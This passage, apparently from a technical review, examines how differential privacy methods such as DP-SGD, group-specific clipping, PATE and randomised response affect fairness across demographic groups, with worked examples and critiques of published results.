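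Both terms vanish as the data grows if the number of groups, g, stays fixed, but neither shrinks if g grows as fast as the data. Zhou and Bassily show that the rate is nearly the best possible when every group supplies the same number of records, so a better algorithm could not avoid this.

### Whether the data decide the direction

Theorem 4.4 limits the size of the change but not its direction. *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?* tries to predict the direction from the distribution of the data. It assumes that each group has its own classifier and equal numbers of positive and negative cases. It adds Gaussian noise to people's features, not to gradients or parameters.

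For each group, they measure how easily a classifier can separate the positive cases from the negative ones. Their measure is the Chernoff information between the two distributions of features, P₀ and P₁:

C(P₀, P₁) = −min ln ∫ P₀(x)^(1−u) · P₁(x)^u dx, over all u between 0 and 1

A group's Chernoff information, C, is zero if the distributions are identical, and the best possible classifier has an error rate of at most e^(−C). The Chernoff difference is the gap between the two groups' values of C. The researchers treat it as a measure of unfairness in the data themselves.

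If both distributions are bell curves with the same variance σ², then C = d²/(8(σ² + η²)), where d is the distance between their averages and η² the variance of the added noise. Noise therefore does the most damage to a group whose values were tightly clustered. Let A be the group with the larger distance d. The researchers proved that the outcome depends on B's variance divided by A's:

- Case 1: The ratio lies between (d_B/d_A)² and d_B/d_A. Noise first widens the Chernoff difference and later narrows it.
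- Case 2: The ratio is below (d_B/d_A)². The difference falls to zero, then rises slightly before falling again.
- Case 3: The ratio is at least d_B/d_A. The difference never increases.

The researchers gave one numerical example of each case. The table shows those examples with noise of variance 1 added, along with the lowest possible error rates, which follow from the normal distribution.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
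|---|---|---|---|
| Chernoff difference, without noise | 1.3 | 11.1 | 4.9 |
| Chernoff difference, with noise | 3.9 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| Error in A and B, without noise | 0.03% and 0.1% | 18% and 0% | 0.06% and 20% |
| Error in A and B, with noise | 0.08% and 7% | 19% and 12% | 2% and 33% |

The researchers conclude that privacy can hurt fairness in Case 1 and help it in Cases 2 and 3. The error rates only partly support this. In Case 2 the groups become more equal because group B's error rises a lot, while group A's does not fall. In Case 3 the Chernoff difference more than halves, but the gap in error rates widens from 20 points to 32. The two measures move in opposite directions because the Chernoff difference compares errors by ratio, and group A's error rises about thirtyfold while group B's rises by about two thirds.

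In Case 2, the researchers also found that some noisy classifiers were fairer than noise-free ones with the same accuracy, an effect they call "free fairness". But anyone with the clean data can add the same noise before classifying, so noise cannot create new options. The effect probably arose because the noise-free comparison varied only one group's decision threshold.

The analysis also assumes that the classifier is applied to noisy features in use, although the privacy guarantee covers only the training records. In all three examples, the best threshold lies halfway between the two averages, with or without noise. A lender with plenty of data who trained on noisy records but judged new applicants on their true features would therefore lose no accuracy in either group.

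The amount of noise is also a problem. If each record has length at most 1, the simplest calibration in the study adds noise with a variance of about 94 at ε = 1 and δ = 1/100,000. Even the best classifier would then be wrong about 46% of the time on noisy features. Tighter calibrations need less noise as the dataset grows, but are valid only for certain loss functions.

For real data, the researchers built a neural network that estimates Chernoff information from samples. With 10,000 samples per class, its estimates were accurate for up to about 20 features and clearly too high beyond 30. On six features of the Adult data, with groups defined by sex, the difference hardly changed as noise increased. On a survey of US high school students, with groups defined by race, it rose slightly and then fell. On handwritten digits, where one "group" was threes and fours and the other was sevens and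 nines, the difference fell steadily.

The flat result on Adult is consistent with the experiments in which DP-SGD reduced accuracy more for men than for women. Chernoff information describes the best classifier that unlimited data would allow, so it does not reflect harm from clipping, gradient noise or a group having too few records.

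## Training methods that aim at both privacy and fairness

Every method for reducing the unequal harm from DP-SGD is subject to the same privacy accounting. Doubling a person's sampling rate (how often batches include their record) or clipping bound roughly doubles their ε, and doubling the noise roughly halves it.

When ε is fixed, a small group's size limits its influence on training relative to the noise, as the example of the rare eights showed. Some methods help small groups by holding back the larger ones, and others make better use of the small groups' gradients. Public data is not subject to this limit because it needs no privacy protection.

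### Separate clipping bounds

Xu and colleagues give each group its own clipping bound. At every step, their algorithm counts how many gradients in each group are longer than a base bound C₀. It then sets the bound for group k to

C_k = C₀ · (1 + (share of group k's gradients longer than C₀) / (share of all gradients longer than C₀))

If 90% of one group's gradients exceed C₀, compared with 45% overall, that group's bound is 3C₀. A group at the average gets 2C₀.

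The algorithm scales the noise to the highest bound, so the group with that bound receives exactly the promised ε. The lower a group's bound, the stronger its protection, roughly in proportion. The algorithm also adds noise to the counts, because they come from raw gradients. The noisy counts used only about 0.01 of ε, and to keep the total at 6.55 in the digit experiment, the algorithm ran 19 fewer steps out of about 12,800.

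The table gives the accuracy lost to privacy in that experiment, in points.

| Training method | Twos | Eights | All digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD, bound of 1 | 7.1 | 68.1 | 10.8 |
| DP-SGD, bound of 5 | 1.5 | 11.0 | 2.4 |
| More weight for small groups | 15.1 | 15.1 | 15.0 |
| Separate bounds | 2.8 | 4.3 | 2.9 |

Giving small groups more weight equalised the losses mainly by improving accuracy on eights, but it lowered accuracy on twos and overall. Separate clipping bounds did much better, but the second row shows that the standard model was badly tuned. When nearly every gradient is longer than the bound, raising the bound fivefold has the same effect as raising the learning rate fivefold, because the clipped gradients and the noise both grow fivefold. The 11-point loss is therefore a better baseline than the 68-point loss.

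Separate clipping bounds for each group also reduced accuracy losses on the Dutch census, from 15.3 points to 1.6 for men and from 4.6 to 0.9 for women. When Xu and colleagues kept 30,000 men but only 10,000 women, DP-SGD lowered accuracy by 24 points for women and 9 for men. Separate bounds reduced these losses to 4.4 and 2.8 points. Weighting by group size overcorrected, raising women's accuracy by 2.5 points and lowering men's by 14.

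The method's gains on images have not held up well. Esipova and colleagues tested it on the same digit task at a similar ε, and accuracy on eights fell 24.9 points instead of 4.3. In *What You See is What You Get*, Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022) could not get good overall accuracy from it on their image datasets, though it worked on the Adult income data.

One possible reason is that the method depends on counts that are hard to estimate for small groups. In the digit experiment, the noise on each count had a standard deviation of 8, but an average batch contained only 2.3 images of the digit eight. The estimated share of long gradients among those images was therefore mostly noise.

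### Penalties and global scaling

Tran and colleagues, whose formula splits the harm into clipping and noise, proposed adding a penalty for each part to the training loss. For each group a, the penalties are proportional to

|⟨g_a − g, g − ḡ⟩| and |Tr(H_a) − Tr(H)|

Here g and ḡ are the average gradients before and after clipping, and H is the Hessian for the whole population. The clipping penalty is zero when clipping slows learning for the group as much as for the population, and the noise penalty is zero when the group's loss is as sensitive to noise as the population's.

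Fairness penalties target the causes of unequal accuracy loss directly, but they complicate privacy. DP-SGD protects people by clipping each record's gradient separately, whereas these penalties depend on group averages, so one person's record can change the gradients of others in the batch. The guarantee holds only if the algorithm also computes those averages privately. Esipova and colleagues found that the published code handled only tasks with two labels and did not scale to images. On the Dutch census data, women's gradients also grew much longer than under the other methods.

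Esipova and colleagues instead use global scaling, a version of DP-SGD that shrinks nearly all gradients by the same factor, C/Z, where Z is meant to be at least the length of the longest gradient. In the earlier invented batch, nine people had the gradient (1, 0) and one had (0, 10). With C = 1 and Z = 10, these become (0.1, 0) and (0, 1), and their average is (0.09, 0.1). This average points in the same direction as the original one, (0.9, 1.0), but it is only a tenth as long, while the noise is as large as before.

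The algorithm can't look up the longest gradient without using private data, so it adjusts Z during training, raising it when a noisy count shows too many long gradients and lowering it otherwise. It clips any gradient longer than Z to length C. The count can be so noisy that including it left ε unchanged to three significant digits. Unlike separate bounds, global scaling needs no record of group membership, which helps where the law or company policy forbids collecting it.

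Esipova and colleagues also trained networks at ε = 2.49 to classify gender in celebrity photographs, and compared the results for people with and without eyeglasses. About 12% of the men and 2% of the women wore them.

| Training method | Accuracy without eyeglasses | Accuracy with eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|
| Non-private | 95.8% | 89.7% |
| DP-SGD | 86.5% | 74.0% |
| Separate bounds | 91.8% | 79.7% |
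| Global scaling | 94.2% | 84.5% |

Global scaling reduced the accuracy lost to privacy in both groups and narrowed the gap between their losses from 6.4 points to 3.6. But people with eyeglasses still lost about three times as much accuracy as the others (5.2 points against 1.6), a larger ratio than under DP-SGD.

Demelius and colleagues, who found that tuning alone does not reliably remove the harm from DP-SGD, also tested global scaling. They concluded that it may not be robust, because its results depended on the hyperparameters. Both clipping methods can help, but neither is a dependable substitute for tuning a model and checking how it performs on each group.

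### Sampling small groups more often

Kulynych and colleagues' algorithm instead draws members of small groups into batches more often, so that every group supplies the same number of examples on average.

Suppose one group makes up 1% of the data and another 99%. The algorithm samples the small group at 50 times the usual rate and the large group at about half the usual rate. The overall privacy guarantee is the same as for ordinary DP-SGD at the higher rate, so by the rough formula for ε, the developer would need about 50 times as much noise to match the guarantee at the usual rate. The large group's ε would then be about 99 times smaller than the small group's, so its members would get far more protection than the developer promised.

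On CelebA, with groups defined by sex and blond hair, the method cut the accuracy gap between groups by 40 to 60 points at ε between 2 and 12. Overall accuracy was about 8 points lower than with DP-SGD. The results were similar on another face dataset. On photographs of plants and animals, the gap narrowed but overall accuracy fell sharply, probably because the smallest group was so small that its members needed a very high sampling rate. On the Adult data, the method produced a smaller gap than using separate clipping bounds at the same ε, but overall accuracy was also lower.

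Without privacy, this kind of sampling often fails with large neural networks. The network can fit every training record whatever the sampling rate, so a small group can have excellent accuracy in training and poor accuracy on new people. Kulynych and colleagues show that differential privacy limits this difference. For any behaviour that we can score from 0 to 1, the average score on training records and on new people can differ by at most

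(e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1)

Apart from the δ term, this is the same as the limit on memorisation. It is already 76 percentage points at ε = 2, so the theorem guarantees little at the values tested. The measurements are better evidence, since the gap between training and test accuracy for the worst-served group on CelebA shrank as privacy became stronger. In a separate comparison where privacy was not a requirement, the private algorithm reached 86.0% accuracy on that group, against 82.4% for non-private training with the same kind of sampling and a penalty on large parameters.

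*Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) addresses the unequal privacy protection. Its method samples struggling groups more often but lowers their clipping bounds so that everyone has the same guarantee. Each group's largest possible influence on an update does not increase, but it is spread over more examples, which makes the updates less erratic.

### Votes and public data

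Private aggregation of teacher ensembles (PATE) adds noise to votes instead of gradients. As in PATE-GAN, each teacher is a model trained on a separate slice of the private data. The teachers vote on labels for public, unlabelled examples, and a new model trains on the labels with the highest noisy vote counts. Each person's data can affect only one teacher's votes, and the privacy loss grows with the number of examples the teachers label.

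PATE's teachers train without clipping, so they can learn from unusual records. But splitting the data leaves each teacher with few members of a small group. If 250 teachers share 500 images of the digit 8, each gets two on average. In 2021, Uniyal and colleagues found that PATE also harmed underrepresented groups more than others, but much less severely than DP-SGD did. The public examples must also include the small group, or the new model cannot learn about it.

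Pretraining on public data uses no privacy budget. It helps small groups because the network has already learned general features, such as edges and shapes, so a few private examples may be enough to adapt it. Large batches help because they allow a larger noise multiplier. When that multiplier is well below 1, halving it far more than doubles the privacy loss, so training with small batches and little noise uses the budget inefficiently.

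Berrada and colleagues used both techniques for chest X-rays, and their private and ordinary models had similar gaps between patient groups. This is the best result so far for a realistic task, but it depends on public images that are useful for every group.

### When people choose different levels of privacy

Some people may want more privacy than others. In a medical study, patients with a stigmatised disease have more to lose from a leak, so they may ask for a smaller ε. An algorithm can grant this by sampling them less often or clipping their gradients more. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) show in *INO-SGD* that the model may then become worse at recognising the disease, even if the data contain equal numbers of people with and without it.

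They derive a condition under which a small step is sure to reduce the loss of both groups. In simplified form, it is

1 + cos(θ) · (pull of the less private group / pull of the more private group) > ς

where θ is the angle between the two groups' gradients and ς a small positive number that depends on the problem. If one group has ten times the pull, cos(θ) must be above about −0.1, so the condition fails once the angle exceeds about 96 degrees. The more private group's loss may then rise while the other's falls. With equal pulls, the condition fails only when the gradients point in almost opposite directions.

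INO-SGD sorts each batch by loss and gives less weight to a fixed number of the examples with the lowest loss, which the model already handles well. Discarding the easiest half of the batch would break the privacy guarantee, because adding one person could change which other people's gradients are used.

Reducing the weights gradually avoids this. Suppose everyone has a clipping bound of 1 and the four easiest examples have weights of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. If a new person joins with an even lower loss, they get a weight of 0.2, and the other four weights rise to 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Each of the four gains 0.2 and the newcomer adds 0.2, so the total change is at most 1, the same limit as without the weights. The algorithm therefore uses no more privacy budget than the one it modifies.

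On standard image datasets, INO-SGD raised accuracy by about 10 points for some of the people with the strictest privacy. On two of the datasets, recall (the share of a class's images that the model recognises) fell moderately for people with weaker privacy. Overall accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. In most of these tests, each data owner held all the images of one class, an extreme case in which nobody else's data can make up for an owner's reduced influence.

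Tian and colleagues treat this imbalance as separate from the harm caused by clipping and noise, and they compare INO-SGD mainly with the algorithm it modifies. But INO-SGD also helped weaker groups within a single owner's data, where everyone had the same ε. That suggests it might also reduce the accuracy gaps that clipping and noise cause, although it has not yet been compared directly with global scaling or separate bounds.

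### Algorithms that enforce a parity rule

The methods described so far are designed to equalise accuracy, or the loss of accuracy, across groups. Other algorithms are designed to satisfy a parity rule such as equalized odds. The impossibility theorem for pure differential privacy doesn't apply to them because they guarantee only approximate fairness with high probability.

In 2019, Jagielski and colleagues published two such algorithms in *Differentially Private Fair Learning*. Both protect each person's group membership, such as race, rather than the whole record. This suits a lender who may use income data freely but must keep race confidential.

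The simpler algorithm adjusts an existing model. It counts how many people fall into each combination of group, true outcome and model decision, and adds Laplace noise to each count. The noise has scale 2/ε because changing one person's group lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1. The algorithm then uses the noisy counts to choose how often to override the model's decisions in each group so that the error rates match.

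At ε = 1, the average error in a count is 2. This error alone shifts the estimated true positive rate by about 5 points for a group with 40 people who would repay, and by 0.05 points for a group with 4,000.

This algorithm needs an applicant's group as an input at decision time, which may itself count as discrimination under the law. The other algorithm avoids this by building fairness into training. It retrains the model many times, each time raising the penalty for errors that widen the gap between groups, and adds noise in every round. Because every round uses the private data, all the rounds have to share one privacy budget.

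Jagielski and colleagues found that the trade-off between accuracy, fairness and privacy can be milder if the model is allowed to use group membership when making decisions. For example, suppose two groups are the same size and have the same number of repayers, and a lender approves 92% of repayers in group A and 90% in group B. A lender who can use group membership can close the gap by refusing about another 2% of group A's repayers.

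A lender who can't use group membership to close a gap in approval rates must rely on a feature that differs between the groups. Suppose the lender approves car owners, who make up 55% of group A's repayers and 45% of group B's. Refusing a random fifth of them lowers the two groups' approval rates by 11 and 9 points, which closes a two-point gap. But this turns away 10% of all repayers, compared with 1% if the lender could use group membership. Privacy noise adds errors to the measured gap, and correcting each error without group membership turns away about ten times as many repayers.

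Later algorithms extended this work to neural networks and larger datasets. In 2021, Tran, Fioretto and Van Hentenryck used penalties that grow during training as long as a fairness rule is violated. In 2023, Lowy, Gupta and Razaviyayn published an algorithm for demographic parity or equalized odds that provably converges even when each step uses a small batch. Training settles on a solution to an objective that combines accuracy and fairness, but this does not guarantee that the final fairness gap is below a set limit. *Fairness Meets Privacy* gives such a limit for demographic parity.

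### How fairness rules can expose small groups

A fairness rule can also weaken privacy. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular person was in a model's training data. Learning this can be harmful in itself, for example if everyone in the data has a criminal record. In a simple version, the attacker infers that the person was in the data if the model's loss on their record is unusually low.

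*On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness* (Chang and Shokri, 2020) tested how equalized odds affects such attacks. The experiment used 2,500 artificial records, 20% of them from a minority group. Only a tenth of the minority had a negative label, so this subgroup had about 50 records, half of them used for training. Chang and Shokri trained neural networks with and without a strict equalized odds rule, and none of the networks used differential privacy. The table gives the accuracy of attacks that used a separate threshold for each subgroup. Guessing would be right half the time.

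| Subgroup | Share of data | Attack accuracy without the rule | Attack accuracy with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority, negative label | 2% | 61.8% | 69.2% |
| Minority, positive label | 18% | 52.4% | 52.5% |
| Majority, negative label | 40% | 52.8% | 53.4% |
| Majority, positive label | 40% | 52.2% | 51.6% |

The rule required the network to make as few errors on the smallest subgroup as on the others. That subgroup was already the most exposed to attack, and the rule made it more so. For one record, attack accuracy rose from 63% to 93%. With so few records to learn from, the network apparently memorised them, and its training accuracy on the subgroup rose from 50% to 79%.

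Memorisation also limited the benefit. The equalized odds gap fell from 37 points to almost zero on the training records, but only from 43 points to 27.5 on new records. Enforcing equalized odds therefore reduced privacy for members of the smallest subgroup, while the model still violated it for new people from that subgroup.

These attacks used the best possible threshold for each subgroup, which an attacker could find only by knowing the training set, so the figures are closer to a worst case than to what an outsider would achieve.

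*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* repeated the comparison in 2026 with five fairness methods, several types of model and six real datasets, and found that improving fairness does not always reduce privacy. A method that retrains the model under a fairness constraint, like the one Chang and Shokri used, reduced exposure for random forests but did badly for decision trees and neural networks. Reweighting the training records reduced exposure modestly. Adjusting a model's outputs after training made attacks little better than guessing, but changed some groups' accuracy unpredictably.

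The smallest groups were usually the most exposed, with or without a fairness method. The audit explains this with an approximation in which a record's effect on predictions for its group is inversely proportional to the group's size. In a group of 25 training records, each record is 4% of the group's data, so removing one noticeably changes the predictions for that group.

### Adding differential privacy to fairness methods

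Differential privacy limits this exposure for every group, whatever fairness rule the training includes. But the formal limit is loose when ε is large. At ε = 8, even pure differential privacy would allow an attack to be correct up to 99.97% of the time, so any further protection has to come from how the algorithm behaves in practice.

In the audit, private training usually reduced the success of attacks to within 2 points of random guessing, even at fairly high values of ε. But its effects on accuracy were large and uneven. On data about customers who accepted or declined a bank's offer, private training raised the accuracy of random forests by 14 points for younger customers who declined and 3 points for older customers who declined. It lowered accuracy by 55 points for younger customers who accepted and 43 points for older customers who accepted, leaving it below 5% for both groups.

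Accuracy collapsed in both age groups for the same outcome. This pattern looks more like a model that predicts "declined" for almost everybody than like harm to particular subgroups, which is how the audit describes it. Such a model reveals little about its training data and can satisfy several parity rules, but it is useless for finding customers who want the offer. The audit also notes that private models often looked fairer because every group's accuracy had fallen.

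Differential privacy did not reliably protect the smallest groups, either. On the Compas re-arrest data, one underrepresented subgroup lost up to 49 points of accuracy at ε = 3 and 5. Attacks on this subgroup still did more than 2 points better than guessing with four of the five fairness methods at ε = 3 and with all five at ε = 5, so it did not get the protection that other subgroups received.

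### Counting exposure as a harm

Naidu argues that fairness audits should count such exposure as a harm. The proposal, from 2026, is to compare what each group gets from a model with the privacy it gives up. For each group, it computes

ratio = rate of positive decisions / (training accuracy − test accuracy)

Naidu calls a model equitable when the ratio is the same for every group. The ratio's denominator is a difference that measures overfitting, which limits how well a simple membership inference attack can work. If the difference is below 0.001, the method uses 0.001 instead. Conveniently, an auditor needs only ordinary accuracy figures to compute the ratio.

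One test used online biographies to predict whether a person was a professor or a nurse. Without differential privacy, the model predicted "professor" for 86% of men and 33% of women, and overfitted by 2.9 points for men and 4.5 for women. The ratio of the first figure to the second was about 29 for men and 7.5 for women, so women gave up more privacy and received fewer favourable predictions. On the Adult income data, with groups defined by race, the non-private model was fairest by this ratio, whereas models with ε of 5 or 10 were fairest by demographic parity.

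Naidu presents the underlying principle, that a group with more exposure should receive more benefit, as one ethical position among several. Someone who believes that fairness means equal treatment would look only at the decisions. Another position is to make the worst-off group as well off as possible. The principle also has a difficulty in that the exposure falls on people in the training data while the benefits go to later applicants, so giving new applicants more loans doesn't compensate the people whose records leaked.

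The ratio is also hard to interpret when a positive decision is harmful, as with a prediction of re-arrest. If one group has twice the rate of harmful predictions and twice the exposure of another, it is worse off on both counts, but the groups' ratios are equal, so the model would count as equitable under this measure.

The overfitting results weaken Naidu's main finding on Compas, that African-American defendants have both more exposure and worse predictions. At ε = 5, overfitting was 0.65 points for both African-American defendants and the others. At ε = 0.5 and 10, it was slightly lower for African-American defendants. The difference in ratios at these settings therefore comes almost entirely from the difference in predictions, which demographic parity already measures.

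Measured exposure was also very small. Naidu ran attacks on all the models, and the attacks' average AUC, a measure of how well they separate members from non-members, was only 0.0013 above random guessing. The overfitting measure correlated with the attack results (0.83), but stronger attacks might find larger differences. When ε is 0.1, overfitting nearly vanishes and the ratio becomes little more than demographic parity divided by 0.001. Naidu also warns that companies could misuse the ratio by arguing that better privacy compensates a group for receiving fewer loans.

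Naidu considered equalising exposure directly but rejected the idea because DP-SGD does not control memorisation group by group. Although this is true of actual memorisation, a developer can control each group's privacy guarantee. Lowering a group's sampling rate or clipping bound gives its members a smaller ε, as the methods of Xu and colleagues and Tian and colleagues show. It also reduces the group's influence on the model, so the group's accuracy would probably fall.

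## Why local differential privacy gives different results

Training methods such as DP-SGD need a curator who holds everyone's raw data. When people randomise their own data instead, researchers often find that a model's decisions become slightly fairer. This seems to conflict with the central results because the two sets of studies add noise to different things. Most local studies randomise only group membership, sometimes with a few other personal attributes, and leave the remaining features and the labels unchanged. They also mostly compare how often each group receives positive decisions, whereas the central studies mostly compare how much accuracy each group loses.

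### Randomised response

Randomised response works for any attribute with k possible values. Each person reports the true value with probability

e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1)

and each of the other values with probability 1/(e^ε + k − 1). The first probability is e^ε times the second, which is the largest ratio that local differential privacy allows.

Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 people in group A, 600 of whom repaid, and 1,000 people in group B, 400 of whom repaid. At ε = 1, people report their true group with probability 73.1%. About 731 members of A and 269 members of B therefore report A, and about 546 of these 1,000 people repaid. Of the 1,000 people who report B, about 454 repaid. The repayment rates of the reported groups differ by about 9 points, while those of the true groups still differ by 20 points.

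For two groups of equal size, randomised response multiplies the gap by (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

| ε | People who report their true group | Gap between reported groups | Gap between true groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.0 points | 20 points |
| 1 | 73.1% | 9.2 points | 20 points |
| 3 | 95.3% | 18.1 points | 20 points |
| 8 | 99.97% | 20.0 points | 20 points |

The gap shrinks more when one group is small. If A made up 10% of the population, the gap at ε = 1 would fall to about 4 points, because 77% of the people reporting A would really belong to B.

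An auditor who knows ε can undo the shrinkage by dividing the measured gap by the same factor, but this also magnifies the sampling error. With 10,000 people and rates near 50%, the gap between two equally sized groups has a standard error of about 1 percentage point. After the correction, it is about 2 points at ε = 1 and 20 points at ε = 0.1. A trusted curator who protected only group membership could instead add Laplace noise to the counts, which would add an error of about 0.6 points at ε = 0.1.

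### How noise in the group column changes decisions

Makhlouf, Stefanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic and Formal Study of the Impact of Local Differential Privacy on Fairness*, worked out when randomised response narrows the gap between groups in a model's decisions. They assume a simple model that predicts the more common label among training records with the same features and group. The model trains on reported groups but uses people's true groups when it makes decisions.

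Suppose that, among applicants with a certain income, 60 members of group A repaid and 40 defaulted, while 45 members of group B repaid and 55 defaulted. Without privacy, the model approves A and refuses B. Write p for the probability of a truthful report. Among people who report B, the expected number who repaid minus the number who defaulted is

−10p + 20(1 − p)

When p is at most 2/3, meaning ε is at most ln 2 (about 0.69), this is zero or more and the model approves both groups. If A's surplus of repayers had been 10 and B's shortfall 20, strong enough noise would have made the model refuse both. The gap disappears in both cases, but whether people gain or lose depends on which group has the larger imbalance.

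Makhlouf, Stefanović and colleagues prove that, for people with identical features, the gap in decisions between groups either stays the same or disappears. At ε = 0 the reported group is pure noise, so using it is equivalent to deleting the group column. A lender who wants this kind of fairness could therefore delete the column instead of using a privacy mechanism.

The gap across the whole population can behave differently, because features such as postcode may be proxies for group membership. The researchers assume that no group is ahead at some feature values and behind at others. They prove that randomised response then shifts the overall gap towards the disadvantaged group, but can shift it too far. Here is the artificial dataset they built to show this, scaled up to 1,000 loan applicants.

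| Applicant type | People in A | Would repay | People in B | Would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 2 | 200 | 170 | 440 | 170 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Without privacy, the model approves types 2 and 3 in group A but only type 3 in group B, so the approval rates are 46% and 6%. When ε is below about 0.34, the model also approves type 2 in group B. Most of group B is of this type, so B's approval rate rises to 94% while A's stays at 46%. The gap changes from 40 points in favour of A to 48 points in favour of B. The measured gaps with random forests were 39 and 46 points.

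The same table shows that privacy reduces accuracy for only one group, an effect they did not measure. The model's accuracy stays at 88% for group A but falls from 66% to 46% for group B. This also happens in many DP-SGD experiments, although here the noise affected only the group column.

The researchers also prove that randomised response cannot widen or reverse the gap in true positive rates if people with the same features are equally likely to merit a positive decision in both groups. This result is true but adds little, because under that condition the model already gives both groups the same decision for the same features, and mixing the groups does not change which label is more common. The gap therefore stays the same.

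In tests on real data, privacy reduced the gap in the rate of positive decisions between Black people and others from 21 percentage points to 15 on the Compas re-arrest data and from 13 to 9 on bar exam results. The gap between men and women on the Adult income data shrank slightly. Results on 1,000 German loan applications showed no stable trend. In that data, whether men or women had the better repayment record depended on their credit history, which violates the assumption behind the theorem.

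### Randomising several attributes

Arcolezi, Makhlouf and Palamidessi (2023), in *(Local) Differential Privacy has NO Disparate Impact on Fairness*, tested seven local methods on three datasets. The methods included randomised response and subset selection, in which people report a small set of values that probably includes the true one. The researchers randomised four attributes in the training records, trained models made of many decision trees, and tested the models on unaltered records.

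On the Adult data, the non-private model predicted a high income for women 44% as often as for men. At ε = 0.25 this ratio rose to about 48%, and the difference between the two rates fell from 37 percentage points to about 34. Accuracy fell by about one percent. Results for other parity measures were similar, and randomised response and subset selection gave the best overall balance.

The title is stronger than the results support. On one dataset, the task is to predict which of 98,739 people in Texas have public health insurance. The non-private model was 17 points more accurate for one of the two disability groups than for the other, and local privacy widened this gap to about 30 points. Of the study's four fairness measures, the accuracy gap is the closest to what studies of central differential privacy report.

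The results also depended on how the researchers divided ε among the four attributes. They compared an equal split with a split proportional to the number of values each attribute can take. In the Adult data, sex has 2 values, race 5, native country 41 and age 74. Under the proportional split, sex receives 2/122 of ε, so even when ε is 10, people report their true sex only 54% of the time. This probably explains why the fairness gains on Adult persisted at every ε under the proportional split but vanished at high ε under the equal split.

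Randomising only the protected attribute may do little if other attributes reveal it. Makhlouf, Arcolezi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Multi-dimensional Local Differential Privacy on Fairness*, compared adding noise to the protected attribute alone with adding noise to several sensitive attributes. On one of their three datasets, the gap between groups in positive decisions fell from 23 points to 15 with only the protected attribute randomised, and to zero with several randomised. On another, the gap vanished at ε = 0.1 with only the protected attribute randomised, and at the weaker privacy setting of ε = 2 with several.

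Gaps in accuracy, by contrast, stayed the same or grew. Noise sometimes created unfairness when the non-private model was already nearly fair. On the Adult dataset, with a positive outcome defined as an income above $10,000, the false positive rates of men and women were close in the non-private model but moved apart when noise was added.

Makhlouf, Arcolezi and colleagues also varied how common positive outcomes were. The disadvantaged group lost more accuracy when positive outcomes were common, and the advantaged group lost more when they were rare. The reason may be the same as for DP-SGD on the Adult data, where a model with less information defaults to predicting the more common outcome.

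### Noise designed to reduce the gap

Randomised response treats both groups alike. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh asked which locally private rule minimises the gap in positive labels between reported groups. They consider only rules that use the full privacy budget, because otherwise the best rule would always be pure noise.

For two groups, the answer is lopsided. Members of the larger group report a group by tossing a fair coin. Members of the smaller group tell the truth with probability

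1 − e^(−ε)/2

which is 82% at ε = 1. If the groups are equal in size, either one can toss the coin. In the example with repayment rates of 60% and 40%, this rule reduces the gap at ε = 1 to 7.0 points, compared with 9.2 for randomised response. Even as ε grows without limit, half of the larger group still misreports, and the gap in the example never rises above 13.3 points. At high ε, the smaller gap therefore comes from the deliberate misreporting and has little to do with privacy.

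Ghoukasian and Asoodeh then try to link fairer-looking data to fairer decisions. Their theorem compares two models trained on different datasets. Both must approve people at the rate positive labels occur, and no other such model can improve accuracy or the gap in positive decisions between groups without worsening the other. If the two models are equally accurate and each group's share is the same in both datasets, the model trained on the data with the smaller gap in labels also has the smaller gap in decisions.

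The condition that group shares stay the same fails for the optimal mechanism, which the theorem is meant to support. At ε = 1, this mechanism turns two groups of equal size into reported groups of 66% and 34%. In general, it makes the smaller group look larger at every ε above zero. Randomised response preserves the shares only when the groups are equal in size.

The theorem also measures each model's gap on the groups in its own training data, which after randomisation are the reported groups. In the example, a model that predicted every label correctly would have a gap of 7 points between reported groups and 20 points between true groups.

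The experiments are better evidence because they measure fairness on the true groups. On the bar exam data at high ε, the optimal mechanism nearly halved the gaps between men and women in positive decisions and true positive rates, with accuracy close to the non-private model's. The next table compares it at ε = 1 with two methods that aim only at fairness. FairProjection adjusts a trained model's outputs, and FairBalance reweights the training records.

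| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | Fairness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | FairProjection | 86.1% | 11.5 points, positive decisions |
| Adult | Optimal mechanism | 86.1% | 11.0 points, positive decisions |
| Compas | FairProjection | 68.1% | 26.8 points, positive decisions |
| Compas | Optimal mechanism | 68.1% | 24.3 points, positive decisions |
| Bank marketing | FairBalance | 84.5% | 8.6 points, true positive rates |
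| Bank marketing | Optimal mechanism | 90.1% | 3.7 points, true positive rates |
| German credit | FairBalance | 70.4% | 19.7 points, true positive rates |
| German credit | Optimal mechanism | 76.3% | 19.7 points, true positive rates |

The mechanism did not perform best on every measure. On the German credit data, its mean equalized odds gap was 20.6 points, compared with 17.2 for FairBalance, although the margins of error overlap. The comparison also lacks a model trained without the group column, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the design of the noise and how much from hiding the group.

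### Enforcing parity without knowing anyone's group

A lender may have to prove that its decisions do not discriminate by race even though the law forbids it from asking applicants their race. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2020) proposes that people report their group through randomised response, and shows how to train a fair model from these reports.

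They first prove that a model that ignores the reported group satisfies demographic parity, equalized odds or accuracy parity exactly for the reported groups if and only if it satisfies the same rule exactly for the true groups. In the example with equal groups, this is because the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by a positive number, so one is zero only when the other is. But a small measured gap does not imply a small true gap.

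When a model uses the reported group, the measured gap can be zero while a gap remains between the true groups. Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, the groups are equal in size, and ε = 1. By reported group, the approval rates are 54.6% and 45.4%. The lender equalises them by refusing a random 17% of the approved people who reported A. Both reported groups now have a rate of 45.4%, but 52.6% of the true members of A and 38.2% of the true members of B get a loan, a gap of 14 points.

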